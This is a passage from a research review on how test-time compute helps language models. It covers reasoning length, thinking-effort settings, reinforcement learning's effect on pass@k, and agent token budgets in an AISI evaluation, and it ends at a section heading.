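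The 100-billion-parameter threshold applied to the models of the time. Developers now train small models to reason at length, so size is no longer a good guide to whether a model can benefit at all. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning on reasoning in Qwen-4B raises accuracy by 24.1% but uses 4.5 times as many tokens. More demanding styles of reasoning may still require a large model. *StyleBench* (2025), which compares several styles, found that those that explore alternative branches helped mainly on hard tasks such as AIME and the Game of 24, and only with large models.

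### Larger models sustain longer chains

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out long chains of steps, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. Every turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the larger models kept the total correct for far more turns.

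Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. At a constant 99% reliability per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Reliability fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues found part of the reason by planting wrong totals in the conversation. The more errors a model's earlier answers contained, the more new ones it made. This also happened in models with over 200 billion parameters, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

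Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do within one answer while staying at least 80% accurate. Without written reasoning, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to one mistake in about 540, 1,900 and 9,800 steps. Such models would score almost the same on a short test. Majority voting increased the number of additions only slightly, so parallel attempts were a weak substitute for serial reasoning on this task.

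The more recent *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) relates the size of the problems a model can solve to its number of parameters. It tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The four tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, and finding an item in a list. Each model attempted 100 problems of each size, from 2 items to 500.

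Success fell roughly exponentially with problem size n, in proportion to e^(−n/ν). This is the r^n formula again, with r = e^(−1/ν), so ν measures how long a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν rose from 26 in the smallest model to 364 in the largest. The fitted relationship was

ν ∝ parameters^0.69,

so doubling the parameters multiplied the manageable length by about 1.6. The exponent was also between 0 and 1 on the other three tasks.

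These values of ν imply that the smallest model handles each number correctly about 96.3% of the time, and the largest about 99.7%. If success started at 100% and fell towards zero, the smallest model would get 68% of ten-number sums right and the largest 97%. For hundred-number sums, the figures would be 2% and 76%, so the largest model's advantage would grow from 29 points to 74.

The larger models did not need systematically fewer tokens for a correct answer. Both strong and weak models write longer chains for larger problems, but the strong models more often end with the right answer. This fits the view that stronger models gain more from longer reasoning, although Laber and colleagues varied the problems rather than the budget. They also counted a chain as wrong if it was unfinished after 75,000 tokens. Small models often gave no answer to large bracket problems, so they may have failed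 some problems because they did not stop reasoning.

### Gains from a higher thinking level

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they think, which allows a more direct test. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) ran 11 models at several levels of this setting on 820 new problems. The problems combine several kinds of reasoning with common knowledge. In one, the model gets a letter dated 1955 and has to say where the meeting it describes took place. The model should notice that the letterhead has a ZIP code, which did not exist until 1963.

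Patel and colleagues placed every combination of model and thinking level on one ability scale. Their equation is

log-odds of the score = a · (θ − b) + judge leniency,

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. On a typical problem with a = 1, a gain of 0.92 multiplies the odds by 2.5. This raises an expected score of 50% to 72%, or one of 10% to 22%. Equal gains in ability are therefore unequal in percentage points, as with Elo.

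Ten of the models have results at both the low and the high level:

| Model | Ability at low | Ability at high | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.03 | 1.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| GPT 5 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | −0.76 | −0.02 | 0.74 |
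| Gemini 3.1 FL | −0.91 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.91 | −0.71 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4 Opus | −0.92 | −0.63 | 0.29 |

The correlation between starting ability and gain is only about 0.1, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction (95% interval about −0.6 to 0.7). Models that start at almost the same level gain clearly different amounts. For example, Gemini 3.1 FL and Claude 4.5 Haiku both start at −0.91, and Gemini gains more than four times as much.

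A model's generation seems to matter more than its starting ability. Claude 4.6 Opus gained three times as much as Claude 4 Opus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT 5.4 and GPT 5 gained the same. Within a generation, the smaller model gained more in two of three pairs, with GPT 5.4 Mini gaining more than GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 FL more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may be because developers have become better at training models, including small ones, to use long reasoning.

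GPT 5.4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, gained only 0.012 from the last increase in reasoning effort, from high to extra high, and GPT 5.4 gained 0.013. The test left room for larger gains, since even the best configuration earned full marks on only about 39% of the problems. These results show diminishing returns for two strong models, but they don't show whether a weaker model would have gained more from the same increase.

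A level such as "high" also means different things in different models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) lists five settings for GPT-5.6, from none to extra high, but only three for Kimi K3 (low, high and max). "High" is the second-highest setting in both, but the highest in OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Moving from low to high could triple the tokens in one model and multiply them by ten in another. The gains in the table are per setting, so a large gain may partly reflect a large increase in tokens.

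Comparing two models from one developer reduces this problem. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for both sizes at low and high effort, in percent:

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | Gain | gpt-oss-120b | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 → 91.7 | 54.6 | 50.4 → 92.5 | 42.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 → 60.7 | 23.3 | 47.9 → 62.4 | 14.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 → 71.5 | 14.7 | 67.1 → 80.1 | 13.0 |
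| Aider Polyglot | 16.6 → 34.2 | 17.6 | 24.0 → 44.4 | 20.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 → 10.9 | 6.7 | 5.2 → 14.9 | 9.7 |

The smaller model gained more on the first three tests. The larger one gained more on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where both models stayed below 50%. This looks like the hump from the one-problem formula, with the stronger model gaining more on hard tests and less on easier ones. The pattern is not perfect. When the models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam, the smaller one gained slightly more, 11.0 points against 9.9. (AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are without tools in the table.)

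On easy tests, stronger models can gain less from longer reasoning because they already score near the maximum. On the easy tasks in *BeyondBench* (2025), more reasoning raised GPT-5-nano's score from 52% to 96%, while GPT-5 and o3 stayed near 97%. Difficulty also affects how much a single model gains. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that high effort raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 54% to 69% on the hardest third of the questions but brought no clear benefit on the easiest third.

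Longer reasoning also helps less when the model lacks a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Patel and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, in which going from low to high thinking raised ability by about 0.8 on problems labelled as temporal reasoning but by about 0.34 on those labelled as biology. A strong model can therefore appear to gain little from longer reasoning because the test mostly measures what it remembers.

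### Answers that run out of tokens

Under hard token limits, the ranking of models can reverse as the limit rises. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per question. On GSM8K with 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 49%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led all four models with 95%, a gain of 46 points, while LLaMA could have gained at most 29.

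In this comparison, the model that was weaker at the small budget gained more. But scores under a token limit depend partly on how briefly a model writes, because a reasoning model such as GPT-OSS scores zero on any question where it is cut off before answering. On the GPQA science questions, Qwen-3 32B had not finished 60% of items after 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore compared the models only on questions that all four had finished. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS still led Qwen on GSM8K, by 96% to 93%. On the MATH-500 competition problems, GPT-OSS led on the full set, but Qwen led on the finished questions. So the ranking reflects both reasoning ability and which models finish in time. Finished questions tend to be easier, so this check does not show how Qwen would do on the rest with more tokens.

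One of the reversals also means little because the scores were so low. The smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, ranked first on GPQA with 512 tokens, but it scored only 21%, and guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

A tight token limit can hurt stronger models more. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a 27B model scored 95.5% when it answered directly but only 18.4% when it reasoned first within a 512-token limit. An 8B model fell from 93.1% to 56.9%. The larger model lost 77 points and the smaller one 36 because larger models tended to write longer chains of reasoning. Raising the limit would improve the larger model's score more, but mostly by letting it finish reasoning that it could have skipped.

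Laber and colleagues compared correct answers from models in one family and found that reasoning chains did not get systematically longer with model size. Chain length seems to depend on a model's training as well as its size.

Cut-off answers can also make very large models look worse than small ones. In a table by Zeng, Hua and colleagues, the trillion-parameter Kimi model scored 0% on AIME and Qwen-4B scored 30%. Kimi's answers averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, which suggests they all hit a token limit, while Qwen's averaged 7,683. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Qwen is better at mathematics, or that Kimi would gain nothing from longer reasoning.

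### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Some models do worse when they reason for longer, which researchers call *overthinking*. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied this in two models of the same size, R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems. They made each model reason for a set number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" if it began to stop early and forcing it to answer when it reached the limit.

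| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Up to 12,000 tokens, the stronger model gained 28 points and the weaker one gained 23. Over the next 4,000 tokens, the stronger model lost 0.9 points and the weaker one lost 1.8. Taken at face value, these results mean that the stronger model benefited more from long reasoning and lost less from too much of it.

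The rise in accuracy is more convincing than the fall. R1-32B's loss amounts to about half a problem, since each of the 60 AIME problems is worth 1.7 points. Zhou and colleagues' counts of how often its answers changed also don't match the scores. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which would be a net loss of 18 problems, or 30 points. But the reported accuracy rose by about one point over the same range.

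Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report overthinking, meaning that a model answered a question correctly with a small token limit and wrongly with a larger one. After they excluded unfinished answers, this still happened on 19% of GPQA questions for LLaMA-3 8B. However, a higher limit does not make a model write more if it has already finished. They used settings meant to give the same output every time, so an answer completed within 512 tokens should be identical under a limit of 4,096. Unless the models knew their limits, small differences between supposedly identical runs are a more likely explanation for the changed answers than longer reasoning.

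Other evidence compares a model's long and short answers when nothing forces their length. Zhou and colleagues found that R1-32B was right 54% of the time when it wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47% when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. But models write more on harder problems, so the longer answers would have a lower success rate even if every extra token helped. On the medical benchmark *Medmarks* (2026), for example, the two gpt-oss models did better at high reasoning effort, even though they used more tokens on the questions they got wrong.

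Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by using only questions for which a model had written both short and long answers. On the easier questions, short answers were more accurate for all eight models. On the harder ones, the models differed:

| Model | Short answers, hard questions | Long answers, hard questions |
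|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B (not a reasoning model) | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 53% |
| R1-32B | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Chat (not a reasoning model) | 12% | 6% |
| DAPO-32B | 5% | 5% |

Longer answers were more accurate than shorter ones for Qwen3-32B and less accurate for DeepSeek-R1, which has about twenty times as many parameters. The other three 32B models, QwQ-32B, R1-32B and DAPO-32B, showed almost no difference. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on short answers predicts whether its longer answers are more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their reinforcement learning methods, some of which favour short chains while others keep long ones coherent. Their comparison cannot prove that length caused the differences in accuracy, since a model may write a long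 answer because it has already gone wrong.

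## How does reinforcement learning change the gain from extra attempts?

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems in one attempt without adding parameters or repeating its pretraining. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers can hold size and pretraining fixed by comparing the trained model with its *starting model*, the same network before RLVR.

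### How training concentrates a model's answers

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each training problem, often eight. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then an *advantage* of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation.

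Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a picture of two problems to show a possible side effect. To put numbers on it, suppose the starting model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. A group of eight answers includes a right one 83% of the time for A but only 15% of the time for B, so training mostly reinforces whatever works on A. The same parameters produce the answers to both problems, so the model may start using A's approach on B, where it fails. If A rises to 90% and B falls to 0.1%, the average coverage of the two problems is:

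| Attempts | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 82% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the starting model with one attempt, but lower with ten. Going from 1 attempt to 100 adds 82 points to the starting model's score and 10 to the trained model's.

The gain would have shrunk even if training had left B at 2%. The trained model would then go from 46% with one attempt to 93% with 100, a gain of 47 points. Researchers have mostly argued about whether RLVR lowers coverage at large k, because that bears on whether it teaches a model anything new, but the gain can shrink even if coverage at large k doesn't fall.

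### When the starting model overtakes

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested related models on programming and visual reasoning. Most models made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

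In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 43.2 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 39.5 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 |

Over 450 training steps, the gain from extra attempts fell by 23 points. About 18 of those points came from a higher score with one attempt, and 5 came from lower coverage. The loss of coverage also depended on the training method. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished 0.1 to 0.6 points above the starting model at 256 attempts.

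The trained models solved few problems that the starting models did not. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the trained 7B model solved 19 at least once, and the starting model solved all of those and four more. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model did not solve, and the starting model solved 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

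Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had clearly higher coverage than its starting model across the whole range of k. Two reasoning models of the same size can therefore gain different amounts from repeated sampling, depending on whether they learned from their own attempts or from a teacher.

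### Lucky answers

Lucky answers can inflate coverage at large k, as they may have done for the small Pythia models on MATH. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and a language model judged its reasoning to be correct too. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR-trained version. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts.

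The trained model did not lead on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, the starting model soon found correctly reasoned solutions too. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Lucky answers probably explain part of the starting models' late gains, but the estimate of how much relies on an 8B judge that can make mistakes. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times and reviewed some of its hardest decisions by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand to AIME problems that the 7B starting model rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six clear cases. They saw the same reversal in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test.

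Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Pass@k* that coverage can mislead when there are few possible answers. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage within 8,192 attempts. They prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. Across five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, GRPO raised the share of problems solved in at least 20% of attempts from 15% to 23%, and the share solved in at least 80% of attempts from 1% to 12%. A user who can't recognise a right answer benefits from this reliability even if coverage at large k falls.

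### Why coverage falls, and how to keep it

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute much of the loss to training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, and 256 attempts at that rate would almost never all fail. Further training on the problem can't noticeably raise its coverage at k = 256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives. (The single success may have been lucky, so the argument is weaker for problems the model solves very rarely.)

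Their own training runs fit this account. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average one-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number that the starting model had. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports similar turnover under GRPO, with 6.3% of problems lost and 5.4% newly solved. Some of this turnover is due to chance, since a model can fail every attempt at a problem it rarely solves.

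Chen and colleagues then changed the method to concentrate on problems that the model had rarely or never solved. When every attempt at a problem fails, their version lowers the probability of those wrong answers, which makes other answers more likely. The table gives scores with 1 and 256 attempts:

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | Modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% → 96.2% | 77.5% → 93.0% | 75.6% → 96.6% |
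| AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 53.3% | 10.8% → 46.7% | 9.9% → 63.3% |

The GRPO-trained model fell behind the starting model between 4 and 8 attempts on MATH-500, and between 8 and 16 on AIME. The modified training kept coverage at or above the starting model's level on both tests. On MATH-500, the model with modified training gained 21 points from extra attempts and the starting model gained 32, because the scores were approaching 100%. On AIME, it gained 53 points and the starting model gained 46, so the stronger model benefited more from extra attempts. The result is promising but needs a larger test, because AIME has only 30 problems and the difference in final coverage is three of them.

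### Can reinforcement learning add new solutions?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can widen coverage comes from ProRL, a method that trains for many more steps on a wider range of tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL widened coverage on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those in its training, but plateaued on others. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes ProRL's performance stalling, and even starting to decline, after thousands of steps.

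*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an RLVR project in which the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. Because of this result, the developers cancelled a planned longer run. They had not tried ProRL's method, so the result doesn't contradict ProRL's findings.

A controlled experiment from July 2026 gives clearer evidence that reinforcement learning can help a model find new solutions. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model to apply known rules for replacing strings of symbols, one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single symbol. The harder problems needed more steps than fit within the model's 256-token limit, so it generally had to combine several steps into one to solve them. Before reinforcement learning, the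 model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Qwen3-4B showed the same effect when simplifying logic circuits. On 160 circuits that were too long to simplify step by step within the token limit, the trained model solved 57 in 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. Every success by the trained model used at least one valid shortcut. It also applied a shortcut that its training had never required, which suggests it had learned a general operation. But the token limit made these problems hard, and a higher limit might have helped the starting model far more than extra attempts did.

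The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32. The model may already have learned most of what it could from those questions.

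*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (August 2026) still describes the dispute as active. Standard RLVR on mathematics problems usually leaves coverage at large k about the same or lowers it, while training with some other methods or on some other tasks raises it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to current leading models, whose training is much longer and more varied.

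### Reasoning models against ten times the compute

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (also known as *Think Deep, Think Fast*) that general-purpose models fell short of reasoning models even with about ten times the inference compute. They gave models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct up to 256 attempts per question and tried voting, self-judging and revision, all without an outside checker. If RLVR only makes existing solutions easier to find, enough extra attempts might be expected to let the general-purpose models catch up.

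Wang and colleagues call the level at which the general-purpose models stop improving the *reasoning floor*. This plateau can lie well above zero, unlike the floor described earlier, where a model never succeeds. They acknowledge that an outside checker might raise it.

The conflict with Yue and colleagues comes partly from scoring, since coverage requires only one correct attempt, while majority voting is right only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a general-purpose model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and training raises the rate of right answers to 60%. With 256 attempts, coverage is nearly 100% both before and after training, but the vote goes from almost always wrong to almost always right. Training can therefore reduce the gain in coverage while increasing the gain from voting.

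Most of the reasoning models in *Think Deep, Think Fast* were also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raises coverage, so general-purpose models could fall short of these reasoning models even if RLVR added no new solutions. The gap between the two groups therefore shows the value of reasoning training in general, but doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

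### Fewer separate attempts, longer chains

Reinforcement learning may also change which kind of test-time compute helps most. A model that has learned to check its work and start again can fit several tries into one answer. If each try succeeds 5% of the time and the model can detect a correct one, allowing eight tries in an answer instead of one raises its accuracy from 5% to 34%. A model that always stops after its first try would need eight separate attempts and a perfect verifier to match that. Training would then have increased the gain from a longer chain, but reduced the gain from separate attempts because a single answer would already score higher.

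There is good evidence that reinforcement learning reduces the gain from separate attempts, at least for coverage on mathematics problems with standard RLVR. The evidence that it increases the gain from longer chains is less direct. When Wang and colleagues cut reasoning models off early and asked for an immediate answer, accuracy fell towards that of general-purpose models. This suggests that the reasoning models' advantage depends on their long chains, but interrupting a model mid-solution may also lower its accuracy in ways that a model trained to answer briefly would avoid.

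*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models find mistakes in mathematical proofs. Raising the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort increased its score from 61 to 75 out of 100, while sampling several judgments brought no substantial gain. The test can't show that reinforcement learning caused this difference, because it has no results for the same model before that training.

Separate attempts can still replace a long chain of reasoning when a reliable verifier is available. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a reasoning model skipped its long chain and wrote several short answers in parallel. With a perfect verifier, it matched the accuracy of long reasoning in about a seventh of the time. On two sets of formal proofs, it also used a quarter as many tokens.

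A direct test would compare one pretrained model before and after RLVR, using short and long token budgets and allowing one attempt or many. None of these studies ran this test. Researchers would also have to make the starting model use the longer budget. Otherwise, they could not distinguish learning to reason for longer from learning to reason better with the same number of tokens.

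## Do newer AI agents gain more from very large token budgets?

An AI *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It runs a command or uses another tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Its token budget usually covers what it reads as well as what it writes, and it rereads its history at every step. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens therefore uses 10 million tokens in 100 steps, even if it writes only a short command each time. (Rereading takes less computation than these totals suggest, because the system can store much of its earlier processing.)

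Most studies of agents compare newer releases with older ones. A newer release is usually stronger in the sense used here, but its pretraining, reinforcement learning and practice with tools may all differ. These studies can therefore show whether stronger agents gain more from large budgets, but not whether a larger training run is the reason.

### Testing six models beyond the usual budgets

The most detailed study comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in the same simple agent program on five benchmarks. When an agent's history exceeded 130,000 tokens, the program replaced earlier steps with a summary, so the agent could keep working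 for millions of tokens.

Each model made ten runs at each task and could submit many answers per run. In five runs, the agent was never told whether an answer was right. In the other five, it got the result after each submission, and a fully correct answer ended the run. A run also ended if the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer.

A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, so the scores resemble coverage and overstate how often an agent without feedback would settle on the right answer. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered most scores but didn't change the study's findings on long runs and separate attempts.

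The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators usually allow and the full budget in this study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
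| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small partly because its usual budget was already close to the maximum. If each benchmark's score kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase in tokens would add about 9 points on TerminalBench, 12 on FrontierMath and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. It would add only 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and almost nothing on HealthBench.

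McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, run with a similar agent program that gave feedback. In the first, ten models attempted 71 challenges with up to 50 million tokens per run. In the second, The Last Ones, five models attempted a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network with up to 100 million tokens per run.

### Higher scores and steeper curves

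The study measures trends across releases with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all model pairs in which the newer model has the higher value, minus the share in which it has the lower value. Six models make 15 pairs, so a correlation of +0.60 means that the newer model has the higher value in 12 pairs and the lower value in 3.

| Benchmark | Release date and score at full budget | Release date and rise per tenfold increase in tokens |
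|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| TerminalBench | +0.87 | +0.60 |
| FrontierMath | +0.87 | +0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.73 | +0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.41 | +0.20 |
| HealthBench Hard | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Newer models generally score higher at the full budget, except on HealthBench. They may have been ahead at small budgets too, so their higher final scores don't establish that they gained more from the extra tokens. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. If that budget is too small for any agent to finish a task, every model starts at zero, so the model with the highest final score also has the largest gain.

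The second column avoids that problem by measuring each curve only after the model has solved 5% of the tasks. It gives the average rise in score per tenfold increase in tokens from that point until the curve flattens or the budget runs out. Newer models' scores clearly rose faster on the cybersecurity challenges. They probably did on TerminalBench and FrontierMath too, although six models with no real trend would show a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. The other three benchmarks show little or no trend.

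A steeper rise suggests that the newer models' curves have changed shape. If training had only shifted the curves towards smaller budgets, as it roughly did for the Llama models in repeated sampling, every complete curve would have the same average slope. But some of the older models' curves may be incomplete, and their average slope would be lower even without a change in shape if the budget ran out before the steep middle section.

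On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off first, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. The difference was less clear without feedback. Each of the 12 problems is worth 8 points, and they come from a public set that newer models may have seen in training.

On TerminalBench and the cybersecurity challenges, every model was still improving at the largest budget, so the results don't show which would level off first. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 was apparently stuck near the minimum score, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

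### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues divide progress from one model release to the next into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. *Reliability* is how often its runs succeed on those tasks, and *efficiency* is how few output tokens a successful run needs. They fitted a regression for each part and scaled release date so that its coefficient gives the predicted difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

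| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Newest model's tokens as a share of the oldest's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | +49 | +22 | 25% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 67% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 81% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear difference |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear difference |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 | no clear difference | 51% |

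Reach improved on every benchmark. On the cybersecurity challenges, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, it improved most on the harder tasks. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench. The efficiency figures cover only the tasks each model can solve, and newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues compared the models only on tasks they could all solve, newer models still needed fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks.

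These three kinds of progress affect the value of extra compute differently. Greater reach makes strength and test-time compute complements, because if a newer agent can solve a task with enough tokens and an older one never can, only the newer one gains from a larger budget.

Greater efficiency can make a newer agent gain more or less from a larger budget, depending on where the budget starts and ends. Suppose an older agent needs 8 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 2 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 4 million helps only the newer agent, while raising it from 4 million to 10 million helps only the older one.

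A more reliable agent gains more from a long run but less from a second run. Suppose that, with enough tokens, the older agent succeeds in 40% of its runs at a task and the newer one in 80%. Raising the budget from too few tokens to succeed to enough adds 40 points to the older agent's success rate and 80 to the newer one's. A second independent run then raises the chance of at least one success by 24 points for the older agent and only 16 for the newer one.

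The regressions cover results at the full budget, so they don't show how much of the improvement would have appeared with fewer tokens. A newer model that solves more tasks than an older one with 50 million tokens may also solve more with 1 million.

### One long run or ten short ones

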